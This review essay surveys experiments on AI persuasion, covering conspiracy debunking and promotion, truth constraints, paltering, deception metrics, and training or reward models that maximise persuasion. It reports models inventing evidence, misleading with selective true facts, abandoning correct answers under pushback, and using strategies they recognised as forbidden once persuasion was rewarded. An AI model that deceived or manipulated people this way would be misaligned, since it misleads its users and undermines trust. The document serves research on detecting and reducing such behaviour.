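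People who trust AI may also differ from others in other ways, so this comparison cannot show that trust itself causes the difference. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* gives better evidence of cause, though it deals with economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned 2,144 Americans to read different messages before a conversation with GPT-4.1. The strongest message warned that the model's training data favoured the opposing party, and showed a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's leaders.

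People who saw no warning lowered their agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who saw the strongest warning lowered it by 0.86 points, a drop 28 percent smaller (16 to 40). They also wrote more and argued back more, so they seem to have actively resisted the AI's arguments. A milder warning of bias towards the other party had a similar effect.

Both results suggest that the AI keeps roughly three-quarters of its usual effect when people have little trust in it. An AI with a reputation for bias would therefore persuade less, but most of the effect doesn't depend on trust. But no one was warned that the AI's facts were false, and a believer who thought it was inventing evidence might react quite differently.

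### Which believers changed their minds

If people respond to evidence, those who are more willing to revise their beliefs should respond more. Costello and colleagues tested this with a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, which 623 participants in the first 2024 experiment completed about 12 days after the conversation. Participants answered, for example, whether their beliefs matter more than evidence against them. The conversation reduced belief by 19.8 points among people one standard deviation above average in open-mindedness and by 12.3 points among people one standard deviation below.

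That fits the content explanation, but changing their minds may also have led people to describe themselves as more open-minded. This is less likely because average open-mindedness scores were about the same in the treatment and control groups. The statistical evidence for the difference is also modest. Its confidence interval excludes zero, but in a Bayesian analysis the data were about equally likely whether or not the difference was real.

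Participants in Study 2 also reported whether their friends and relatives shared their theory. This comes closer than the earlier studies to testing Oktar's claim that some beliefs persist because they tie a person to a group. The effect of the conversation did not clearly depend on their answers. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and relatives agreed with them most, the effect was still 7.3 points, though well below the overall average of about 13. Participants were asked only about agreement, so it is unclear how many of this quarter risked losing a friend by changing their minds.

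The single message's effect seemed to depend more on these ties than the full conversation's did. The message reduced belief by 13.3 points among people with relatively little support for their theory and by 6.0 among those with a lot. It reduced belief by 14.6 points among people who considered their theory unimportant and by 6.7 among those who considered it important. The corresponding gaps for the full conversation were smaller and not statistically significant. Dialogue may therefore be more useful with committed believers, but this is speculation because the two formats did not differ reliably in this respect.

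Having heard counterarguments before made little difference to how much people's belief fell. But among people who had heard them, belief fell less in those who considered them weak (9.4 points) than in those who did not (16.4 points). Some people who considered them weak may be quick to dismiss evidence, while others may hold theories with more truth in them.

### What counted as evidence

The case for evidence over rapport is strong for conversations like these, but the experiment can't show which kind of evidence mattered, because the no-facts prompt removed specific facts, sources, logical arguments and alternative explanations all at once. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this and propose varying the amount, selection and sourcing of evidence separately. The analysis of individual claims suggests that choosing the right evidence and reasoning well from it may matter more than quantity.

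The experiments also didn't test rapport fairly on its own. In the no-facts version, the AI had to tell people they were wrong without giving reasons, which may be irritating however warm the tone. No version increased rapport beyond the usual level or gave the model a method designed around it, such as deep canvassing. The closest test is the "street epistemologist" chatbot, which offered no counterevidence and worked no better than reflecting alone. A better experiment would test high and low rapport with both high and low levels of evidence, to show whether rapport helps people accept evidence they would otherwise reject.

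No version varied whether the evidence was true, which is the most important limit on what the experiments show about accurate persuasion. The inform-only prompt did ask for accurate information, but the researchers did not compare the accuracy of the model's claims across versions. They instructed GPT-4.1 to extract claims "regardless of whether they are true or false". The experiments therefore show that people respond to claims offered as evidence, but not how much the truth of those claims matters. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o could also use such conversations to promote conspiracy theories.

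Some evidence suggests that the AI persuades better when its conclusion is true. A web-searching model classified the theories of 906 Study 1 participants as false or mostly false. Among these people, belief fell by about 13.4 points in the baseline version and 2.9 in the no-facts version. This gap of 10.5 points is larger than the 7.2-point gap for the whole sample, as one would expect if an AI that is allowed to use evidence has more of it when the theory is false. In the versions of both studies that allowed evidence, belief also fell by an average of 20.6 points among people who thought the moon landings were faked, but did not fall among the 17 whose theories concerned MK Ultra. These groups differ in other ways, and 17 people are too few to support a firm conclusion. If this pattern holds, it would give an honest persuader an advantage when the facts support its case, unless a dishonest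 one can invent equally convincing evidence.

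## Requiring the model to argue with true claims only

In Study 3 of their 2026 paper on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues tested whether the truth of the AI's claims matters. They recruited 818 Americans who each named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on the 0–100 scale. They randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue against the theory (debunking) or for it (bunking), and participants could send it up to ten messages. People in the bunking group later had a second conversation, in which an AI corrected the claims made in the first.

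In Studies 1 and 2, the researchers allowed the model to lie and invent evidence, and it raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. In Study 3, they instructed it to use "every persuasive tool at your disposal without lying or inventing evidence". The prompt gave it two goals, to persuade and to be accurate in both facts and logic, even if it was arguing for a conspiracy that never happened.

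This truth constraint therefore also prohibited true statements that suggest a false conclusion, since these are not logically sound. The experiment compares permission to lie with a ban on lying, so it can't show how a model would argue for a conspiracy theory if the prompt didn't mention truth.

### Accuracy and persuasion under the constraint

With the truth constraint, 5.9 percent of the model's claims were false when it was bunking and 4.0 percent when it was debunking. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but bunking raised it by only 4.6. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, gives slightly different estimates for Study 3. It also gives the average accuracy rating of the model's claims (0–100), which allows a comparison with Study 2, where the same model was free to lie.

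| | Free to lie (Study 2) | Truth constraint (Study 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim accuracy when debunking | 89 | 91 |
| Claim accuracy when bunking | 77 | 90 |
| Fall in belief from debunking | 12.9 points (10.8 to 15.0) | 11.2 points (9.0 to 13.5) |
| Rise in belief from bunking | 11.9 points (10.4 to 13.5) | 4.8 points (2.8 to 6.9) |

Most of the theories were false, so the model usually argued for a true conclusion when debunking and a false one when bunking. Requiring it to make only true claims reduced its persuasive effect by more than half when bunking, with no detectable reduction when debunking.

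The debunking result is limited evidence that a model can be restricted to true claims without becoming less persuasive, because the model made few false claims even without the restriction. The restriction raised its average accuracy by only 2 points, so a large loss of persuasion was unlikely. The accuracy gap is larger in a comparison with Study 1, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. When that model debunked, its claims averaged only 79 for accuracy, and belief fell by 12.1 points. The truth-constrained model was 12 points more accurate and about as persuasive, but the two models also differed in other ways.

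The study may also have missed a small drop in the effectiveness of debunking under the constraint. By a rough calculation from the intervals in the table, the drop was 1.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.8. The researchers randomly assigned people to debunking or bunking within each study, but they recruited each study's participants separately. The groups' average ages ranged from 47 to 59, for example. Differences between participants could explain a gap of a point or two, but probably not a fall of 7 points in the effect of bunking.

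### Why bunking became less effective

In some of the bunking conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all. The researchers had another language model judge from the first reply in each conversation whether GPT-4o tried to persuade the participant in the assigned direction. GPT-4o failed to do so in 14.8 percent of the bunking conversations, compared with less than 1 percent of the debunking ones.

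The researchers read 60 of these bunking conversations. GPT-4o often began by supporting the theory, then presented accurate information about it and ended up arguing against it. In the conversations where GPT-4o did not try to promote the theory, belief fell by an average of 14.4 points (7.8 to 21.0), about as much as in ordinary debunking.

These figures make it possible to estimate how well bunking worked when the model followed its instructions. If *x* is the average rise in belief in those conversations, then

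0.852 × *x* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.6

The estimated effect of bunking is about 7.9 points when the model does not change sides, compared with 11.9 in Study 2. The constraint reduced the overall effect from 11.9 to 4.6 points, a drop of 7.3. Weaker arguments account for about 4.0 of those points (11.9 − 7.9), and changing sides accounts for the other 3.3 (7.9 − 4.6).

The split depends slightly on the order of the calculation. If the model had changed sides just as often but had otherwise argued as persuasively as in Study 2, belief would have risen by 8.0 points. Changing sides would then account for 3.9 points and weaker arguments for 3.4. In either order, each explains about half of the reduction.

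This is only an estimate. About 60 people were in conversations where the model changed sides, so the fall of 14.4 points is imprecise. At the ends of that figure's confidence interval, *x* would be 6.8 or 9.0. The model that judged compliance agreed with human judges 84 percent of the time and was given only the first reply. If GPT-4o changed sides later in a conversation, that conversation still counted as bunking, so the calculation wrongly attributes the loss to weaker arguments.

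The model also probably changed sides more often when a theory had little true evidence in its favour, so the remaining conversations would tend to cover theories that were easier to argue for. A model free to lie might have raised belief in those theories by more than 11.9 points, in which case the constraint weakened the arguments more than the calculation suggests.

The earlier version of the paper appears to overstate this weakening. It describes bunking in the compliant conversations as 67 percent less effective than in Study 2 and 58 percent less effective than in Study 1. The effect in those conversations was 7.9 points, which is 66 percent of the 11.9 points in Study 2 and 58 percent of the 13.7 points in Study 1, so the reported percentages seem to be the share of the effect that remained.

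Another analysis in the paper fits this interpretation. For each conversation, the researchers generated the first reply GPT-4o would have written if told to argue the other side. They then compared bunking and debunking only for theories it was willing to argue both ways. Bunking was 3.2 points less effective than debunking (0.2 to 6.1), which again implies a rise of about 8 points.

A model that is limited to true claims but willing to argue for a false theory is therefore still fairly persuasive. The limit gave debunking a clear advantage overall, but about half of that advantage came from the model arguing against the theory instead of for it. An operator could try to prevent that with a different prompt or model.

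### Misleading people with true claims

Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect mainly to paltering. The truth-constrained model could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, even though it couldn't invent evidence. To support this explanation, they ranked the bunking conversations in each study by the average accuracy of the model's claims. In the most accurate quarter, belief rose by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3.

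A model arguing that the moon landings were faked could truthfully say that NASA erased the original tapes of the first moonwalk's television signal, that the US government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the moon, and that the government lied to the public about other matters in those years, including the Vietnam War. A listener could easily conclude that NASA had destroyed evidence of a hoax. The model would have left out that television stations kept recordings of the broadcast, and that scientists in many countries have studied the rocks the astronauts brought back.

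All three statements would pass a fact-check, so instructing a model to make only true claims leaves this way of misleading people open.

But the accuracy ratings don't prove that paltering caused the whole rise in belief, because a high average can include the one lie that convinced the listener. If a model makes 39 claims rated 95 and one invented claim rated 0, its average is still 92.6. The model also still made some false claims under the constraint. At 12 or 13 checkable claims per conversation, a false-claim rate of 5.9 percent means about three false claims in every four conversations.

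The most accurate conversations may also have been about more plausible theories. A small share of the theories participants named were true or partly true, and a model can support these without misleading anyone. To find out how much of the effect came from misleading people with true claims, someone would have to read whole conversations and identify the important facts the model left out.

Participants didn't seem to notice that the truth-constrained model was misleading them. They rated the bunking AI as slightly more informative and collaborative than the debunking AI, and their trust in AI rose after talking to either one. This makes sense if people judge an AI partly by whether its claims are accurate.

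Researchers have also found paltering in models that nobody told to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that tells a customer about an investment fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks. The researchers found that paltering became more frequent and more harmful after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. An AI trained to please its users may therefore learn to palter even if nobody tells it to persuade.

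Liang and colleagues also show how hard such behaviour is to measure. When they asked people to identify paltering and three related habits, including vague wording, the raters agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. An AI judge usually matched the majority, but the majority view is a less reliable standard when raters disagree so much.

One alternative is to measure what the listener ends up believing. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a measure called belief misalignment. It requires a list of facts whose truth is known and an estimate of how strongly the listener believes each one. In simplified form,

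belief misalignment = (error after − error before) / number of messages

The error is the sum of the distances between the listener's beliefs and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false claim as 0. Suppose a house has a leaking roof, and a buyer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the roof is sound. The seller truthfully mentions the fresh paint on the upstairs ceiling, and the buyer's estimate rises to 90 percent. The error has grown from 0.5 to 0.9, so this measure detects the deception even though the seller said nothing false.

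In 60 conversations between language models, belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with human ratings of deception, compared with 0.61 for counting false statements. However, adding up the errors can hide a serious deception. If the seller also tells the buyer about a garage and a garden, the buyer's errors about those features might fall by 0.5 each, which lowers the total error even though the buyer is still wrong about the roof. With conspiracy theories, researchers could avoid this by measuring belief in the theory on its own, but they would first have to establish whether the theory is true.

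### Models that refuse to argue for a false theory

The truth constraint works only if the operator includes it, and someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory has no reason to. In Study 4, Costello and colleagues therefore examined what newer models do without it, using Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 with 1,272 participants. They allowed all four models to invent evidence, so any restraint had to come from how the companies had trained them.

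When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to raise belief, it lowered belief by an average of 14.0 points, which suggests that it argued against the theory in most conversations. Belief fell by about as much when the truth-constrained GPT-4o argued against the theory it was told to promote. The developer's training did more to stop GPT-5.2 from promoting false theories than the truth constraint did to stop GPT-4o.

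In August 2025, researchers found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus almost always tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories when instructed to. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined 15 to 20 percent of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them.

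So GPT-5.1 still argued for most of these positions shortly before GPT-5.2 argued against them. The companies may have changed the training a lot between versions, or the two tests may differ in an important way, such as the wording of the prompts. Compliance also measures only whether a model tries to persuade. A model that complies may invent evidence or mislead with carefully chosen true statements, and these problems need different remedies.

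It is also unclear how much a change of belief affects what people do. In Study 4, participants' willingness to post about the theory on social media did not match the change in their beliefs. Someone whose belief rises from 50 to 60 is still unsure, and may not want to risk their reputation by sharing a doubtful story. A rise in belief is therefore a poor guide to how far a theory would spread, although it may still affect how people vote or whom they trust.

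### Who decides what is true

A model under a truth constraint can avoid only the false claims it recognises. Costello and colleagues point out that GPT-4o must have recognised many of its false claims, since it made far fewer when they told it not to lie. But models have much less information about recent events than about old conspiracy theories.

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, an instruction to be truthful would probably not have stopped Gemini from denying Charlie Kirk's murder, which happened after its training data ended. The instruction could even make such an error worse if it led the model to deny more firmly whatever it could not confirm.

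Models also disagree with each other about which claims are true, as *Five frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of 1k real-world fact-check claims* reports. Readers pointed out that the 67% figure exaggerates the problem, since it counts "true" and "mostly true" as different verdicts. But the models in the test also split between "true" and "false" on whether Ukraine had attacked Moscow with drones on a particular day in May 2026. A model without web search had no way to check this, and the test did not let it say so.

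The lack of such an answer matters more for a truth constraint than the disagreement does. A persuader that doesn't know whether something is true should say so, but the instruction in Study 3 was to give "strong, specific evidence". Also requiring the model to state its uncertainty might make it more honest but less persuasive about new events. None of the experiments has tested this.

A model may also abandon a correct answer when someone objects. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models abandoned accurate answers about climate change after users pushed back. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory is likely to push back too. The instruction to debunk gives a model a reason to hold its position that an ordinary chatbot doesn't have, but an instruction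 to be truthful may not be enough.

Operators can influence a model's judgment as well. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how four families of models evaluated pseudo-scientific claims about ethnicity and nationality, and found that their positions were neither stable nor transparent. If a model's verdict depends on settings that the user can't see, the user can't tell whose version of the truth the model is following, even when it is required to make only true claims.

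Web search would help with recent facts, but the model would then depend on its sources. This is a particular problem with conspiracy theories, because they often accuse the institutions that publish the official account.

*Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards of truthfulness, discusses the same difficulty. Nobody knows everything that is true, so any method of deciding what is true will sometimes be wrong, and a government could take control of it for propaganda or censorship. Society could also become stuck with an outdated view. The proposal therefore recommends rules against only egregious falsehoods, and would let AI systems put forward unconventional theories as long as they do so truthfully.

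A rule that the model use only true claims would catch an invented document or a false death toll, which a model free to lie can use to promote a theory. It would do little about paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. A stricter rule could also cover misleading arguments, but someone would have to decide which omitted facts were important and which conclusions were reasonable. People disagree about these much more than about whether a document exists.

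### Training models to persuade accurately

Developers could build an accuracy requirement into a model's training instead of relying on a prompt. Abdulhai and colleagues did this for a simulated seller who had to persuade a buyer to view a house. They measured deception by belief misalignment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and separately scored how well the seller did the job.

| Model | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
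|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, without extra training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on filtered example conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with reinforcement learning to minimise deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning reduced deception by 78 percent. The researchers describe the loss of task performance as insignificant, but the score fell by about a quarter. Training on filtered examples is a better trade-off, since it halved deception with almost no loss of performance. This suggests that much of the untrained model's deception wasn't helping it persuade the buyer, and that removing the last of it was harder.

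Prompts were less reliable. The researchers told two larger models to be truthful and cooperative. With this instruction, belief misalignment was lower for Google's Gemma 2 27B (0.33, compared with 0.48 without it) but higher for Llama 70B Instruct (0.75, compared with 0.67). GPT-4o followed the truth constraint well in Study 3, but other models may not follow one as well.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* tested an accuracy requirement under stronger pressure to persuade. Wei, Desai and colleagues trained two small models to play a prosecutor who must convince a juror, played by another model, that a defendant is guilty. The cases came from historical trials at London's Old Bailey, and each had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify any evidence the prosecutor made up. Training that rewarded only persuasion increased these fabrications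 more than fourfold.

To discourage this, they subtracted a penalty from the reward. Leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting, it became

reward = final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden strategies used

Belief here is the juror's probability of convicting, from 0 to 1. Fabricating evidence is therefore worthwhile only if it raises that probability by more than 30 percentage points. The other forbidden strategies included misrepresenting real evidence, making threats and pressuring the juror to change their mind.

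With the penalty, the two models used 57 and 55 percent fewer forbidden strategies than before training, and their persuasive effect increased by 27 and 26 percent. When the models first learned from honest examples written by GPT-5.4 mini, their use of forbidden strategies fell by 72 and 61 percent, and their persuasive effect rose by 31 and 49 percent. Training without a penalty had increased the smaller model's effect much more, from 0.49 to 0.86, so the accuracy requirement limited how much more persuasive the models became.

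The penalty reduced threats and pressure more than it reduced fabrication and misrepresentation. This may be partly because it counts kinds of strategy, not individual lies, so a prosecutor who has already invented one witness gets no extra penalty for inventing a second. Penalizing each false claim would fix this, but it would make the model more dependent on an accurate fact-checker.

When the researchers listed the forbidden strategies in the prompt, the models at first used somewhat fewer of them, but returned to them during training that rewarded only persuasion. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a strategy was forbidden just before using it. A truth constraint in a prompt may therefore lose its effect if later training rewards the model for ignoring it.

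Teaching the models to recognise fabrications didn't help either. They learned to identify invented evidence almost perfectly when asked about it, but used about as many forbidden strategies as before. Following a truth constraint requires both the ability to tell what is true and an incentive to use that ability, which the penalty provided.

Both training studies used language models as the listeners. In the Old Bailey study, the same model played the juror and judged which strategies the prosecutor used, so the prosecutor may have learned to hide violations that a person would notice. Human listeners might also respond differently to invented evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments provide some evidence from real conversations. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example conversations, made the model's claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate with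 no detectable change in how much it persuaded people.

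## Training and prompting models to persuade as much as possible

The experiments behind this result are also the main evidence that making models more persuasive can make them less accurate. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues, and they published the results in *Science* in December 2025. They reported 76,977 participants across three studies, but some people took part in more than one, so the number of individuals was 42,357.

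Participants rated a policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public, on three questions, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The participants then talked for two to ten rounds with a model instructed to increase their support, and answered the questions again. A control group talked with an AI about something neutral, such as cats or office work.

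Most of the conspiracy theories in the earlier experiments were false, but questions about political policy rarely have a correct answer because they depend on people's values as well as on facts. The political experiments therefore measure only the accuracy of claims, counting those rated above 50 out of 100 as accurate.

### Prompts that ask for facts

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each described a technique, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or supplying information. The last described all six techniques and let the model choose among them.

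The information prompt worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Deep canvassing and appeals to moral values did worse than the basic prompt, although human canvassers may use these techniques better than a model does.

The information prompt also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78 percent of claims were accurate under the other prompts and 62 percent under the information prompt. The figure for GPT-4.5 fell from 70 to 56 percent in one study and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o lost less accuracy.

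The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible for the errors. It told the model to cite specific studies, sound authoritative and "focus on NEW information" that the person was unlikely to know. It didn't tell the model to make sure that the information was correct. Obscure facts usually appear less often in training data, so this prompt pushes the model towards facts it is more likely to get wrong.

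The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than ten with the other prompts. Across all the prompts, each additional claim was associated with a persuasive effect 0.30 points larger (95% credible interval 0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between the experimental conditions, and 75 percent among models that companies had already trained for general use.

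This is good evidence that information matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, and a prompt that produces more claims may also make the model sound more expert. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect. The results were similar when they replaced the number of claims with how much participants felt they had learned.

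Giving the model personal details, such as the participant's age, party or reasons for their opinion, added only 0.4 points. Every model could already respond to whatever the participant wrote, so this result shows that a profile adds little to a responsive conversation, which doesn't necessarily contradict the tailoring hypothesis.

### Larger and newer models

Making a model larger improved both persuasion and accuracy. The researchers gave open models of different sizes the same training in conversation. For every tenfold increase in the computation used to build the model, the persuasive effect rose by 1.8 points and the share of accurate claims by 5.0 points (2.3 to 7.8). The smallest model's claims were accurate 40 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest. Whether making a model more persuasive also makes it less accurate therefore depends on the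 method.

Among the commercial models in the last study, accuracy and persuasion had no simple relationship.

| Model | Persuasive effect, in points | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 | 89% |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | 69% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 81% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 | 76% |

OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o made it about 3 points more persuasive and 12.5 percentage points less accurate. This loss of accuracy is one of the largest in the experiments, but outsiders don't know exactly what OpenAI changed, so the two effects may have different causes. Grok-3 was the least accurate of the four models and nearly the least persuasive, so making many false claims is not enough to make a model persuasive.

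### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training models to be more persuasive. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind.

The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict how persuaded a participant would be at the end of a conversation. They used 56,283 conversations from the first study, for which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. They cut each conversation off after every round, so a seven-round conversation became seven training examples of increasing length. They also trained the model to predict other things, such as the participant's next message, to stop it from learning accidental patterns in the data.

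The reward model then selected replies during live conversations. Each time a participant sent a message, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies (20 in the last study), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The persuading model itself did not change, so any effect on accuracy came from which of its replies people saw.

Using the reward model with the two open Llama models increased their persuasive effect by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It made the small Llama 3.1 8B about as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 GPT-4o.

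About 75 percent of the Llama models' claims were accurate without the reward model, and using it lowered that figure modestly, by 2.2 points. A drop of this size would occur if false claims were about 12 percent more likely than true ones to end up in the chosen replies. This preference is weak, but it could build up over repeated rounds of training.

Extra claims can explain only part of the gain in persuasion. The replies chosen by the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, these would add about 0.35 points, or 0.56 at the higher rate the researchers found within that study. The chosen replies must also have been more persuasive for other reasons, such as answering the participant's objection better.

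The method helped commercial models less, adding 0.6 points on average. Their candidate replies may have been too similar to offer much choice. All the candidates also came from the same prompt, and the researchers expect that choosing between prompts would work better. That could also reduce accuracy further if the reward model often scored replies from the information prompt highest.

A smaller experiment, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), had the opposite result for two kinds of training. Training on good examples made the model more persuasive, whereas training on successful conversations had not detectably increased persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies. Training on which of two arguments had worked better added no detectable improvement.

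The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on conspiracy websites, mainly so that it would stop refusing to write persuasively. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed more minds than the other. They had 835 Americans read texts about ten political issues. Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change of opinion from 0.10 to 0.18 on the researchers' scale (*d* = 0.30), and training on the pairs increased it only to 0.19 (*d* = 0.03).

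The pairs came from the same collection of arguments that the model had just learned to imitate, so they contained little new information, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model learned from tens of thousands of real conversations. Dalmiere and colleagues also report estimates that are hard to reconcile. On average, GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than neutral texts did, but a supplementary analysis estimates that they changed opinions by about 0.13 more among people with a typical initial opinion. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so it is not known whether the conspiracy websites made the later arguments less truthful.

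### What the most persuasive conversations contained

To estimate the effect of combining the best methods, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations that should have been the most persuasive, given their AI model, prompt, training and personal details. The figures in the last two rows of the table are approximate because each is the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were accurate or inaccurate.

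| | Average conversation | Most persuasive 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Accurate claims | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Inaccurate claims | 0.9 | 6.8 |

Participants in the most persuasive conversations read more than three times as many true claims as usual and more than seven times as many false ones. About 6 of the roughly 17 additional claims were false, an error rate of 35 percent, compared with the usual 16 percent.

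Someone could learn more true facts about a policy from such a conversation than from an ordinary one, but they would also read almost seven false claims, none of them marked as false. The conversations also raised support among opponents of the policy by 26.1 points.

### Whether the false claims did the persuading

If the false claims were only a byproduct of making so many claims, developers could remove them without making the model much less persuasive, as long as it could find enough true claims to replace them. That would not work if the false claims were especially convincing.

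Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. This version was 0.7 points less persuasive than one with the ordinary information prompt (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 0.3), so the instruction to make up evidence gave no detectable advantage.

However, the model's share of accurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points lower when it was told to lie. At ten claims per conversation, that would be one more false claim in every four conversations. The model made many false claims even without the instruction, so the experiment compared two fairly inaccurate versions of it. The result shows that telling this model to lie was a poor way to make it more persuasive. It doesn't show how persuasive an invented claim is compared with a true one.

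The researchers also compared all the experimental conditions with an equation of this form:

average change in opinion = *a* + *b* × total claims + *c* × false claims

Here *b* is the estimated effect of one more true claim, and *c* is the difference when a false claim replaces a true one. Adding a false claim therefore has an estimated effect of *b* + *c*.

| Study | One more true claim (*b*) | False instead of true (*c*) | One more false claim (*b* + *c*) |
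|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first conversation | 1.21 | −3.45 | −2.24 |
| Study 1, second conversation | 0.43 | −0.20 | 0.23 |
| Study 2 | 0.49 | −0.35 | 0.14 |
| Study 3 | 0.31 | −0.30 | 0.01 |

False claims were never associated with more persuasion than true ones. In the third study, each additional true claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional false claim with almost no increase. The difference between true and false claims was statistically significant in the first and last rows.

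This supports the byproduct explanation, but the equation compares models and prompts that differ in many ways. The first conversation of Study 1 included very small models that made many false claims and probably argued badly in general, which could explain its strikingly negative figure. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* summed up the research by describing AIs as "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying". The evidence doesn't show this, because nobody randomly varied whether the claims were true while keeping their number and quality the same.

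False claims may matter more when the facts don't support the persuader's position. The truth constraint more than halved GPT-4o's effect when it argued for conspiracy theories. Political questions, however, usually have good facts on both sides, so a model has less need to invent any.

Inventing evidence also seems to help in the simulated Old Bailey trials in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, since the real evidence might not be enough to convince the juror. Of 42 strategies, inventing and misrepresenting evidence were among those most strongly associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, even after the researchers adjusted for the strength of the case. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes, so honest persuasion was possible too.

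After training that rewarded only belief change, the models invented evidence most often when the juror was sceptical. Nearly every trial contained invented evidence when the juror initially put the chance of guilt at 10 percent, compared with 73 percent of trials when the juror started at 50 percent. The models also invented more when they were later asked to sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

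Some of these inventions were probably mistakes. One case was the 1804 trial of a man for killing someone during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The model stated that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night, which was not in the evidence. When the researchers showed models their own inventions and asked whether they were true, the models accepted more of them as training went on, especially when asked in the middle of a trial. Rewarding persuasion may therefore encourage lies and make a model worse at recognising what it has made up.

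The trials suggest that false claims can help persuade a language model acting as a juror, but the political experiments found no sign that such claims helped persuade people.

### A contest with expert humans

Human persuaders can also use facts, so comparing them with AI further tests whether information density explains persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. Those who talked to a persuader did not learn whether it was a human or an AI.

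Three of the experiments covered ten British policies. The AI persuaders, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, all used the information prompt. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. To help them, the researchers let them choose the policies, paid them for time spent on research and offered cash prizes of up to £1,000.

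| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their old conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54 percent, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

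The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6).

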